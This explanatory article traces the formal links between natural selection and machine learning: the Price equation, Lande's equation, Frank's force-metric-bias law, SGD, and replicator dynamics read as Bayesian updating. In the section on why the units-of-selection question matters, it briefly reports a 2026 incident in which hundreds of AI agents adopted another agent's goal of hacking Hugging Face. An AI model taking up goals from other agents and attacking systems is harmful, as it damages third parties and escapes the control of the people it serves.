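# Formal equivalences between natural selection and learning algorithms

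## Natural selection, gradient descent and the units question

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because variants with heritable differences leave different numbers of descendants. A learning algorithm uses data to adjust a system so that the system gets better at some task. The two subjects developed mostly separately, but several equations apply to both. The Price equation is an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into two terms, and it splits the change in a learner in the same way. Replicator dynamics, which describes how the shares of competing variants grow and shrink, has the same form as Bayes' rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. A population under selection with small mutations moves roughly as it would under gradient descent, the method engineers use to train nearly all modern neural networks.

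Hardly anyone disputes the algebra, but people disagree about what follows from it. Above all, they disagree about whether evolutionary biology's long-standing question of what selection acts on makes sense for a neural network.

### Three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the population geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (fitness differences), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin wrote that while all three hold, the population will change.

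The usual example is a herd of deer in which some run faster than others. Fast deer escape predators more often and so leave more young, which tend to be fast too. If one deer in five is fast, and fast deer leave 1.5 surviving young on average while slow deer leave 1, the herd's average is 1.1. A variant's fitness is the factor by which its share of the population changes in one step, which is its own average divided by the herd's: 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36, for fast deer and 0.91 for slow deer. If the young run exactly as their parents did, the fast share rises from 20 per cent to about 27 per cent in one generation. This stops if any of the conditions fails. For example, if speed depended only on the pasture where a fawn grazed, predators would still catch slow deer more often, but the next generation would be no faster as a result.

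Lewontin was struck by how little the conditions require. Any mechanism of inheritance will do, so a trait could pass from parent to young by imitation instead of genes. Natural selection can also occur without scarcity, as when two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use but one divides faster. The individuals do not have to be organisms either. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put an RNA-copying enzyme, the raw materials for RNA and one template RNA molecule in a test tube. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which copied faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical inhibitor. Without the inhibitor, both the mutant and the original RNA doubled every minute. With the inhibitor, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant 2.0, so a mutant that started as one molecule in a thousand would make up about 59 per cent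 of the mixture after 41 minutes.

The conditions do require reproduction. Lewontin considered the view that the complex molecules of the early Earth formed by ordinary chemistry, with none serving as a template for its own production. The mixture would have changed over time, perhaps a great deal, but he saw no possibility of natural selection in it, because nothing in it had offspring. In a 1985 restatement, quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he called the three conditions necessary as well as sufficient for evolution by natural selection. This matters for neural networks because, if the conditions are necessary, a process that lacks one of them is not natural selection, however closely its equations resemble those of selection.

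### Replicators, vehicles and interactors

Molecules, cells, organisms and whole populations can all meet the conditions for natural selection, so biologists have to ask which kind of thing selection is acting on in a given case. This is called the unit of selection, a phrase with several senses that biologists often conflate.

Both a swift deer and its genes could be called the unit of selection. The whole animal runs and gets caught, but it dies after some years, whereas the genes that helped make it swift may exist in its descendants thousands of years later. The biologist Richard Dawkins therefore separated two roles. He defined a replicator in 1982 as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", and genes are the standard example. A vehicle is a fairly discrete thing, such as a deer's body, that houses replicators and helps propagate them.

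The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives Dawkins's reasons for denying that a deer is a replicator. Sexual reproduction breaks up the parent's combination of genes in every generation, and a change to the parent's body usually doesn't reappear in its offspring. A replicator's size depends on the copying process. Dawkins held that each whole chromosome would be a replicator in a species with sex but no exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, and that the entire genome would be one in a species without sex. On this account, the unit is whatever copying leaves intact, and it can't be identified from the organism's appearance.

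The philosopher David Hull thought that "vehicle" was too closely tied to one particular arrangement, in which genes build a body that carries them. He kept "replicator" for an entity that passes on its structure directly, and replaced "vehicle" with "interactor", an entity that interacts as a whole with its environment in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. A deer is an interactor, and a piece of DNA can be one too. Some stretches of DNA multiply within a genome because of their own chemical properties and do nothing for the body. Such a stretch is both a replicator and an interactor, with no vehicle in Dawkins's sense involved.

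This bears on whose "interests" an adaptation serves. In this shorthand, a trait serves an entity's interests if it spread because it helped that entity survive or be copied. Usually a trait that serves an organism's interests also serves those of its genes, as swift legs do in deer. But these interests can conflict, as in an example that Lewontin took from the house mouse. Males with one copy of certain gene variants pass that copy on to more than half of their offspring, which helps the variant spread. Mice with two copies die or are sterile. Where a variant causes sterility, a small population goes extinct if every mouse comes to have two copies. Selection among genes favours the variant, while selection among mice and among populations acts against it, so whether the distorted inheritance is beneficial depends on which entity is meant.

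Dawkins wrote in *Replicators and Vehicles* (1982) that "All adaptations are for the preservation of DNA; DNA itself just is". The deer exhibits the adaptation, but on his view the replicators benefit from it. Others reject the priority he gave to replicators, mainly because selection doesn't require exact copying. Heritability, in its simplest form, is the slope of the line that predicts the offspring's trait from the parents' trait. Perfect copying gives a slope of one. If parents who are 10 centimetres taller than average have offspring who are only 4 centimetres taller than average, the slope is 0.4. Nothing has copied the parents' height, but the population still gets taller if tall parents leave more offspring. Lewontin's conditions require resemblance between parents and offspring, and replicators supply just one kind of resemblance. So the lack of exact copies would not be enough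 to put neural networks outside natural selection, though the lack of offspring might be.

### One step of gradient descent

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and a large network has billions of them. Training means finding good values for them. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly moves one set of parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the error on a random sample of data.

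In each step the computer draws a few examples from the training data, runs the network on them, and measures the error with a formula known as the loss. It then calculates the gradient, a list that gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Then it moves each parameter the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

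or in symbols

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ steps, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

A network with a single parameter is enough to show the arithmetic. Let it multiply its input $x$ by $\theta$, let the loss be the squared difference between the output and the correct answer $y$, and start at $\theta = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.05. The computer draws the example $x = 2$, $y = 6$. The output is 2, so the loss is $(2-6)^2 = 16$. The gradient is $2x(\theta x - y) = 2 \times 2 \times (2 - 6) = -16$, which means that the loss falls as $\theta$ rises. The update gives

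$$\theta = 1 - 0.05 \times (-16) = 1.8.$$

The output for this example is now 3.6 and the loss 5.76. If the same example came up again, the gradient would be −9.6 and the parameter would move by 0.48, less than the previous 0.8 because the error is smaller. But the next draw may be a different example, say $x = 1$, $y = 1$. Its gradient at $\theta = 1.8$ is $+1.6$, so the parameter moves back to 1.72, and the loss on the first example rises to about 6.6. The direction of each step depends on which example is drawn, which is why the method is called "stochastic". Over many steps the parameter settles near a value that is a compromise between the examples.

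Unlike selection on the herd of deer, SGD changes a single network. When the parameter goes from 1 to 1.8, the computer overwrites the old value. It does not keep one network with $\theta = 1$ and another with $\theta = 1.8$, let them compete, and allow the better one to reproduce. Predators can change the herd's average speed only if some deer are already faster than others, whereas SGD computes the direction of change from the error without building any alternatives. Biologists call variation blind when new variants arise regardless of whether they will be improvements, and an SGD step is close to the opposite of that.

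In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, the computer scientist Rudy Arthur (2026) accepts most of this but still classes SGD as a form of selection. He argues that a single network varies from step to step and stays longer near good parameter values than near bad ones because the gradients there are small. He calls this cumulative selection, a wider category that includes natural selection in populations, and concedes that the gradient biases the variation. He is therefore using "selection" in a broader sense, and SGD still does not meet Lewontin's conditions for *natural* selection.

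Another doubt is whether evolution is the right biological process to compare with gradient descent. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) pointed out that evolution produced the brain's layout and its learning rules, while gradient descent is itself a learning rule, chosen by engineers. It would then correspond to learning in an animal's brain during its life. One reply compared gradient descent to the way the bacterium *E. coli* finds food, by alternating between tumbling at random and swimming straight, and swimming straight for longer when conditions are improving. These are forum remarks without data behind them, but the bacterium is a useful case because it moves towards food step by step without any other bacterium having to die or divide.

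### Why anyone wants to carry the question over

Writers on AI apply the idea of selection to gradient descent, often in passing. For example, *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a "selective force" that amplifies weight patterns which reduce the error, much as natural selection refines traits in a population, but it does not establish what the population is in gradient descent.

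There is a practical reason for wanting more than a loose comparison. Companies now deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and people need to know whose goals such a system is pursuing. *Math for AI safety* (2026) disputes the old view that software has no goals and that any goal belongs to the human operator. It cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, after another AI agent, rather than a human, had supplied it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability, traces an agent's goals to six sources: the training data, the examples and rewards of alignment training, those of a further round of reinforcement training, the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and the environment. It concludes that such a system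 is best described as having goals of its own.

That leaves open what "the system" is. The same parameters may be running in thousands of conversations at once, under different instructions. The goals might belong to the parameters, to one running copy, to some part of the network, or to a group of copies that work together. Biologists faced a similar choice between gene, organism and group when they debated the unit of selection. They asked what selection acted on and for whose benefit the trait spread. If training is a kind of selection, the same questions might show which part of an AI system its goals or agency belong to. Even then, three of the six sources (the system prompt, the request and the environment) come into play only after training, so an argument about what training selected doesn't apply to them directly. And in Dawkins's account the beneficiaries of adaptation are stretches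 of DNA, which have no goals, so finding the beneficiary doesn't necessarily identify an agent.

Whether the procedure applies depends on what the shared equations show about training, and there are four main views. The first is that evolution and learning are a single process, of which natural selection and network training are two instances. The second is that gradient descent is a limiting case of selection, which a population approaches as its mutations become very small. The third, which opposes both, is that training changes a network without selecting anything, so there is no unit to look for. The fourth is that selection happens inside training, among the network's outputs and among its circuits, which are groups of parameters that together perform one computation.

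## The Price equation and its application to learning

The Price equation is the most general of the equations that natural selection and learning share, because its derivation requires little more than the definition of an average. It holds for any two collections if the members of the later one can be matched to members of the earlier one. George Price published a first version in 1970 and a more general one in 1972.

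### From an average to the equation

Number the variants in a population $i = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Let variant $i$ make up a share $q_i$ of the population and have the trait value $z_i$. The average trait is

$$\bar z = \sum_i q_i z_i.$$

One step later, the descendants of variant $i$ make up a share $q_i'$ of the population and have average trait value $z_i'$. Descendants keep their ancestor's index $i$ even if their own trait values differ. For example, a fast deer's slow fawn still counts under the fast variant, and $z_i'$ reflects its slowness.

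In these symbols the fitness of variant $i$ is $w_i = q_i'/q_i$. Since the shares add up to one after the step as well as before it, average fitness is always one: $\sum q_i w_i = \sum q_i' = 1$. Write $\Delta z_i = z_i' - z_i$ for the difference between a variant and its descendants. The change in the average is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta \bar z &= \sum_i q_i' z_i' - \sum_i q_i z_i \\
&= \sum_i q_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i) - \sum_i q_i z_i \\
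&= \Big(\sum_i q_i w_i z_i - \sum_i q_i z_i\Big) + \sum_i q_i w_i \Delta z_i.
\end{aligned}$$

The final sum is the average of $w_i \Delta z_i$ over the original population, or $E(w\Delta z)$. The bracket is $E(wz) - E(z)$. Because $E(w) = 1$, this equals $E(wz) - E(w)E(z)$, which is the definition of the covariance of $w$ and $z$. So

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + E(w\,\Delta z).$$

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when variants with a high trait value tend to have high fitness. The other term, the transmission term, includes every change in the average trait value that doesn't come from changes in the variants' shares.

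Each line follows from the previous one by substitution or rearrangement, and none refers to genes, death or time. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, therefore treats the equation as a definition of selection and transmission, not as a prediction. Finding $w_i$ requires knowing how the shares changed or having a separate theory of why they will change. Some critics call the equation vacuous for this reason. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, reaches the same result from the rule for a change in a product, $\Delta(qz) = (\Delta q)z + q'\Delta z$. Summed over the variants, the first term gives the effect of changing the shares while the traits stay fixed, and the second gives the effect of changing the traits while the shares stay at their new values.

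### A worked example

Suppose that a population has three variants, with these shares, traits and numbers of surviving offspring:

| Variant | Share before | Trait | Offspring each | Fitness | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.417 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1.667 | 0.333 |

The average number of offspring is $0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2$, and dividing by it gives the fitness column. The average trait starts at $0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.70$. If offspring are exactly like their parents, the transmission term is zero and the average trait ends at $0.417 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.917$, so selection accounts for the whole rise of 0.217.

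If every offspring falls short of its parent by 0.1, the selection term is still 0.217, but the transmission term is −0.1, so the average rises only to 1.82. If only C's offspring fall short, the transmission term is −0.033, because it weights each change by its share of the new population. C was a fifth of the old population but its offspring are a third of the new one, so fitness affects the transmission term as well as the selection term.

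### Price's general theory of selection

Price thought the idea applied well beyond genetics. He argued this in *The Nature of Selection*, written around 1971 and published two decades after his death (Price, 1995). He wrote that "trial-and-error learning is simply learning by selection", and gave other examples of selection. When crystals form in a solution at equilibrium, the impure ones dissolve while the well-formed ones grow. Teeth outlast other remains and so become more common among fossils. Firms grow or fail in a market, and experiments select among rival hypotheses.

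Price's model consists of flasks and beakers. Each flask holds a solution, and someone pours a certain amount from each flask into its own beaker. If more comes from the strong solutions than from the weak ones, the average concentration is higher across the beakers than it was across the flasks. Price defines selection as any process that produces a corresponding set in which the amounts are non-randomly related to a property of the originals. A member of the new set may consist of the same material as its original, descend from it, copy it, or have some other close relation to it. One of his examples is Mussorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition*, in which each picture corresponds to the bars of music, if any, that the composer wrote about it.

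Price did not work out the case of learning, but it can be sketched from his model. Suppose an animal presses three levers in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the levers deliver one, two and three pellets per press. After some experience, the proportions become 0.417, 0.25 and 0.333, as in the table. The average number of pellets per press rises from 1.70 to 1.92. The selection term accounts for the whole increase, even though the levers do not reproduce.

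This notion of selection is much wider than Lewontin's natural selection, which requires reproduction and heredity. A chemical mixture in which stable molecules outlast unstable ones would meet Price's definition but not Lewontin's conditions. Gardner likewise treats natural selection as one kind of selection, and he names four things that must be specified to apply the Price equation: the unit of selection (the entities indexed by $i$), the arena (the set of all those entities), the character $z$ and the target $w$. In the lever example, the units are the animal's possible responses.

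It is harder to say what $i$ should index in a network trained by SGD. The most obvious choice is the network itself, which gives a single unit with a share of one before and after the step. Its fitness is 1, and the selection term is zero because a covariance over a single case is zero. The Price equation then attributes all of the change to transmission. When the one-parameter network of the previous section moved from 1 to 1.8, for example, the selection term was 0 and the transmission term was 0.8.

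### Variance times slope

The case for bringing SGD closer to selection depends on rewriting the selection term. Draw the straight line that best predicts fitness from the trait, by the usual least-squares method. Its slope is $\beta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z)/\mathrm{Var}(z)$, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) = \mathrm{Var}(z) \times \beta.$$

In the table the variance of the trait is 0.61 and the slope is 0.355, and their product is 0.217, as before. The line fits badly, predicting fitnesses of 0.75, 1.11 and 1.46 where the true values are 0.83, 0.83 and 1.67. Gardner stresses that the product of slope and variance gives the selection term exactly, however poor the fit. Price had already complained that readers mistook his exact equation for one of the linear approximations that breeders use.

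The animal geneticist Alan Robertson had already published the covariance form in 1966, in work on the culling of dairy cattle. In 1979 Russell Lande extended the slope form to several traits at once. His equation replaces the variance with a covariance matrix, a table of the variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair of traits. The slope becomes a list of partial regression coefficients, each giving the effect of one trait on fitness with the others held fixed.

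Suppose that leg length and neck length in the herd of deer each have a variance of 4 square centimetres and a covariance of 2, because deer with long legs tend to have long necks. Each extra centimetre of leg adds 0.05 to fitness, and neck length has no effect. Then the averages change by

$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ 2 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.05\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

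Legs lengthen by 0.2 centimetres, and necks by 0.1 although longer necks do nothing for the deer.

This looks much like a step of gradient descent. The list of slopes gives the direction in which fitness rises, just as the negative gradient gives the direction in which the loss falls, and the covariance matrix takes the place of the learning rate. Unlike a single learning rate, which scales the step equally in every direction, the matrix scales it most in the directions in which the population varies most, and can change the step's direction, as in the neck example. An engineer can choose the learning rate, whereas the covariance matrix is a property of the herd that a breeder measures.

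### Frank's force-metric-bias law

The 2025 paper by Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, builds on this resemblance. It writes $\theta$ for the trait, which can now be the parameters of a network, and states the law as

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}.$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the force, usually the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The metric $\mathbf{M}$ is a matrix that rescales the force in different directions. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ covers parameter changes from sources other than the force, such as momentum from earlier steps, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is noise with mean zero.

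The derivation begins with the Price equation for a set of parameter vectors, each with its own population share. The step just described then gives Lande's equation, in which the selection term is $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{f}$. Here $\mathbf{M}$ is the covariance matrix of the parameters and $\mathbf{f}$ is the vector of partial regression coefficients.

Frank then treats the transmission term in a similar way. Since average fitness is one,

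$$E(w\,\Delta\theta) = \mathrm{Cov}(w, \Delta\theta) + E(\Delta\theta).$$

The covariance on the right again becomes a matrix times a slope, $\mathbf{C}\boldsymbol{\beta}$, and the plain average change is $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$. Their sum is the bias, $\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{C}\boldsymbol{\beta} + \boldsymbol{\gamma}$. In the version of the table where only variant C's offspring fall short by 0.1, $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ is −0.02, because C is a fifth of the parents. The remaining −0.013 is the covariance part, which arises because C also has the most offspring.

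Frank adds the noise term instead of deriving it. The Price equation already accounts for the entire change without a noise term. A separate one makes sense if $w$ stands for expected fitness, as Gardner recommends in many applications, because the noise term then accounts for chance departures from that expectation.

### One parameter vector in place of a population

Frank's last step extends the law from populations to ordinary neural networks by letting the population shrink towards a single point. As the variants cluster around their average, the regression slopes converge to gradients. In the limit, he writes, other aspects of geometric curvature "replace" the covariance matrices as the metric.

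A small case shows what the limit does by itself. Let fitness be proportional to $\theta^2$, and let the population consist of two equally common variants at $1 - s$ and $1 + s$:

| Spread $s$ | Slope | Variance | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 0.0198 |
| 0.01 | 1.9998 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The slope converges to a gradient, in this case 2, the derivative of $\theta^2$ at $\theta = 1$. In general the limit is the gradient of the logarithm of performance, because fitness is relative to the average. If performance is $e^{-L}$ for a loss $L$, the limit is $-\nabla L$, the direction of gradient descent. This convergence follows from ordinary calculus whenever performance varies smoothly with the parameters.

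But as the population concentrates on one point, its variance goes to zero, and so does the change in the average that selection produces. To get a step of useful size, one has to replace the vanishing covariance matrix with something the limit doesn't supply, such as a learning rate. Mutation that restored the spread in every generation would give a small but steady movement. The view that gradient descent is a limiting case of selection starts from this kind of mutation, but Frank's argument at this step doesn't rely on it.

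He relies on what he calls sufficiency, meaning that $\mathbf{M}$, $\mathbf{f}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and the noise are enough to determine how far the average moves. Two populations with the same values of these have the same change in their averages, even if the shares inside them are quite different. So, he argues, the law also describes the movement of a single parameter vector, with $\mathbf{M}$ and $\mathbf{f}$ calculated in some other way. He writes that a covariance matrix "is just a metric matrix", and whether one speaks of a population or of geometry is a matter of interpretation.

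The SGD step from 1 to 1.8 had a learning rate of 0.05 and a force of 16 (the gradient of −16 with its sign reversed). A hypothetical population of 69 networks, 64 with the parameter 0.9375 and five with the parameter 1.8, has an average of exactly 1 and a variance of exactly 0.05. If only the five leave copies, the slope of fitness on the parameter is 16, and the average moves by $0.05 \times 16 = 0.8$, to 1.8. The matrix, the force and the result all match the SGD step, although the computer held only one network. Sufficiency means that the population's average can be recovered from $\mathbf{M}$ and $\mathbf{f}$, but we cannot infer from them that there was a population.

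### Where SGD, Newton's method and Adam fit

Because the metric is free, Frank can sort learning algorithms by how they choose it. Plain gradient descent uses $\mathbf{M} = \eta\mathbf{I}$, where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, so every direction gets the same learning rate. SGD adds noise because each step uses a random sample of the data. Suppose the whole data set consists of the two examples from the previous section and the parameter is at 1.8. One example gives a force of 9.6 and the other −1.6, so the true force is their average, 4, and the noise is plus or minus 5.6. With the learning rate of 0.05, the step that moved the parameter back to 1.72 was the sum of 0.2 from the true force and −0.28 from the noise.

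Newton's method uses a function's curvature as well as its slope to find a maximum or minimum. Its metric is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For the example $x = 2$, $y = 6$, the loss $(2\theta - 6)^2$ has second derivative 8 everywhere. Starting from $\theta = 1$, the step is $16/8 = 2$, which takes the parameter to 3, where the loss is zero. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 moved the parameter only 0.8. Newton's method is rarely practical for large networks, because the number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of parameters.

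Adam is a common refinement of SGD that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. It divides each parameter's step by the square root of the running average of squares. If one parameter has recently had gradients of about 16 and another of about 0.16, the metric for the first is a hundred times smaller, so both parameters move by similar amounts. The running average of the gradients supplies momentum, which Frank classifies as bias. His formula equals Adam's step multiplied by a constant, which a change in learning rate can offset.

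Some methods do keep a population. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, samples parameter vectors around its current best guess, ranks them by performance, and moves the guess towards the ones that did well. The covariance matrix $\mathbf{M}$ in its update describes the distribution it samples from, so $\mathbf{M}$ has the same meaning as in Lande's equation, or something close to it, unlike the learning rate in SGD. Strong selection in nature tends to reduce the variation it acts on, whereas CMA-ES adjusts $\mathbf{M}$ at each step so that enough variation remains for the search to continue.

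### What the derivation proves

For a population, the equation $\Delta\bar\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}$ is an identity, true by definition, whereas the convergence of regression slopes to gradients is a theorem about smooth functions. Frank also gives a reason why the product of a matrix and a gradient should recur in methods without a population. Suppose that a step $\Delta\theta$ gains $\mathbf{f}\cdot\Delta\theta$ in performance and incurs a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top}\mathbf{M}^{-1}\Delta\theta$ for the distance it covers. Setting the derivative of gain minus penalty to zero gives $\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{M}^{-1}\Delta\theta = 0$, and therefore $\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f}$. This result is useful for designing algorithms, but its derivation does not use the Price equation.

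Frank says at the outset that the law covering all these methods is not an empirical hypothesis. At the end of the derivation he calls it "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts", and he locates its value in the insight and unity that the notation brings. The law is universal, so it does not rule out any possible update rule. For any step that improves performance to first order, some positive definite matrix $\mathbf{M}$ turns the gradient into exactly that step, and a step that makes performance worse still fits if the bias term accounts for the difference.

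His treatment of momentum shows how flexible the notation is. For gradient descent with Polyak momentum, he assigns the momentum to $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$, the part of the bias that is independent of performance, and sets $\mathbf{C}\boldsymbol{\beta}$ to zero. For Adam, he assigns the momentum to $\mathbf{C}\boldsymbol{\beta}$ and sets $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ to zero. In a population, these quantities are different statistics that could each be measured, but for a single vector, as he acknowledges, the components of bias lose their statistical meaning.

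Frank describes the metric as inverse curvature in both biology and optimisation, but "curvature" also refers to different things in the two cases. In Newton's method it is the curvature of the performance surface, while in a population it is the curvature of the distribution of variants, which is sharply curved when the variants are tightly bunched. The two measures disagree when, for example, a herd varies widely in a direction where fitness bends sharply. Frank shows that they can be made to agree by giving each possible parameter vector a weight that rises exponentially with its performance. But he calls the assumption behind such weights arbitrary, since a method that updates one vector has no variants to weight and "we must create a notion of alternative parameter values".

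Gardner wrote that every case of selection is a covariance, but that a covariance is a case of selection only if one of its two variables is a fitness, meaning a factor by which some share of a whole has grown or shrunk. No such factor remains when a learning rate and a gradient replace the covariance and the slope. By Gardner's criterion, an SGD step has the form $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{f}$ but is not an instance of selection, unless someone can identify things inside training whose shares change.

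## Replicator dynamics as Bayesian updating and as reinforcement learning

Bayesian updating changes the probabilities assigned to hypotheses, and reinforcement learning changes a policy, meaning the probabilities with which a learner gives each possible output or action. In both cases learning changes the shares of a whole, as Gardner's criterion for selection requires. SGD on a single set of parameters has no such shares. In replicator dynamics, which describes these changes, each variant's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average.

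### Bayes' rule as selection among hypotheses

Let variant $i$ have share $q_i$ and leave $f_i$ surviving offspring on average, a number that biologists call absolute fitness. The population average is $\bar f = \sum_j q_j f_j$, and one generation later the share is

$$q_i' = \frac{q_i f_i}{\bar f}.$$

The ratio $f_i/\bar f$ is the fitness $w_i$ of the previous sections. Bayes' rule gives the probability of hypothesis $H_i$ after evidence $E$:

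$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}, \qquad P(E) = \sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j).$$

Each formula multiplies a share by a factor and divides by the average factor, so the terms match one for one:

| Selection | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Share before, $q_i$ | Prior probability, $P(H_i)$ |
| Absolute fitness, $f_i$ | Likelihood, $P(E \mid H_i)$ |
| Mean absolute fitness, $\bar f$ | Probability of the data, $P(E)$ |
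| Share after, $q_i'$ | Posterior probability, $P(H_i \mid E)$ |

The statistician Shalizi and the mathematician Harper found this correspondence independently, Shalizi in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) and Harper in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2010). Shalizi put it in an appendix, although the analogy had led him to the theorems in the body of the paper.

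Suppose that a coin has a probability of heads of either 0.5 or 0.8, and that both hypotheses start with probability 0.5. If the coin lands heads, the probability of the data is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65$, so the posteriors are $0.25/0.65 = 0.385$ and $0.40/0.65 = 0.615$. A population split equally between variants that leave an average of 0.5 and 0.8 offspring would change its shares in the same way. It would also shrink, but the equation follows only the shares. If the next toss is tails, the likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.2, and the posteriors become 0.610 and 0.390, which favors the first hypothesis. Shalizi describes this as natural selection without variation in a fluctuating environment, where each toss is like a year whose weather suits one variant better than the other.

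Because the factors multiply, the posterior comes to favour the hypothesis with the highest average *logarithm* of the likelihood. Suppose a coin lands heads 65 per cent of the time. The hypothesis that the probability of heads is 0.8 has an average likelihood of 0.59 per toss, against 0.5 for the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But its average logarithm is lower, at −0.708 against −0.693, so the posterior eventually favours the fair coin. In the same way, a variant that leaves more offspring in an average year can still die out if its bad years are bad enough. Both hypotheses about the coin are false. Shalizi proved, under conditions on the data and the prior, that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that diverge least from the true process, even if none of them is correct.

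### Frequency dependence, new variants and mutation

Harper calls Bayesian inference a special case of the replicator equation, because a variant's fitness may depend on how common the other variants are, whereas the likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on the probabilities of its rivals. Suppose that predators learn to look for the more common of two colour forms, so that a form with share $q$ leaves $2 - q$ offspring. If form A has a share of 0.2, it leaves 1.8 offspring and form B leaves 1.2. A's share rises to $0.36/1.32 = 0.273$, and it keeps rising towards one half. Bayesian updating could reproduce this only if a hypothesis's likelihood were higher when its prior probability was lower.

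Some Bayesian tools still apply here. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, is a common measure of how far one is from the other. From the fifty-fifty state to the population, it is 0.223 before the step and 0.116 after it. Harper proved that a mixed state resists invasion by nearby mixtures exactly when selection reduces the divergence from that state to the population at every step that starts nearby. So the population approaches a stable mixture much as a posterior approaches the truth, although the fitnesses are not likelihoods.

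Bayes' rule also never adds a hypothesis. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero has a posterior probability of zero, just as a variant with no members leaves no offspring. In evolution, mutation produces new variants, so Bayes' rule corresponds only to selection.

Mutation among variants already on the list does have a Bayesian interpretation. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) showed that the equation with mutation matches prediction in a hidden Markov model, in which the true state changes at random between observations. If someone secretly swaps the two coins between tosses with probability 0.1, then after the first head the probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.615 for the toss just made, but $0.9 \times 0.615 + 0.1 \times 0.385 = 0.592$ for the next toss. The swaps have the same effect as a 10 per cent mutation rate in each direction.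 If mutation comes before selection, the equation instead gives the probability of the *current* state, which is called filtering.

If the coins were never swapped, a long run of heads would push the probability of the 0.8 coin towards one. Because swaps make old evidence less relevant, the probability instead levels off at about 0.78. Akyıldız concluded that evolution with mutation is closer to tracking a moving target than to learning, by which he meant estimating fixed quantities from all the data so far. This limits the analogy with training, which usually aims to retain what the model learned from earlier data. Whether SGD finds networks in the proportions a Bayesian would assign to them is a separate, empirical question.

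### Games that no set of likelihoods can represent

Game theorists also apply the replicator equation to strategies, with a strategy's expected payoff as its fitness. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) examines when these dynamics can be interpreted as Bayesian updating. In that interpretation, each strategy is a hypothesis about what the opponent will do, and its payoff against each move is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that move. Adding a constant to every strategy's payoff against a given move doesn't affect the dynamics, which depend only on payoff differences between strategies.

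In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player might receive 3 for cooperating with a cooperator and 5 for defecting against one, but 0 for cooperating with a defector and 1 for defecting against one. Defection has the higher payoff in both cases. If the payoffs were logarithms of probabilities, defection would have to assign a higher probability than cooperation to every possible move by the opponent. But each hypothesis's probabilities sum to one, so none can assign a higher probability than another to every possible observation. The 0.8 coin does better on heads but worse on tails. Fitnesses have no such constraint, and a variant may well do better than its rivals in every environment. Fitnesses can still be treated as likelihoods in any single update, since only their ratios matter, but this can fail when the same hypotheses have to cover every possible observation.

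For a player with two strategies, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that the Bayesian reading exists exactly when neither strategy dominates the other. With three or more strategies, the absence of dominance is not enough. For example, if three strategies have payoffs of (0, 2, 1), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) against three moves, no strategy or mixture dominates another. But converting payoffs into likelihoods requires exponentiating them. An even mixture of the first two strategies then gives (4.19, 4.19, 2.72), while the third gives 2.72 against every move, so the Bayesian reading is impossible here too.

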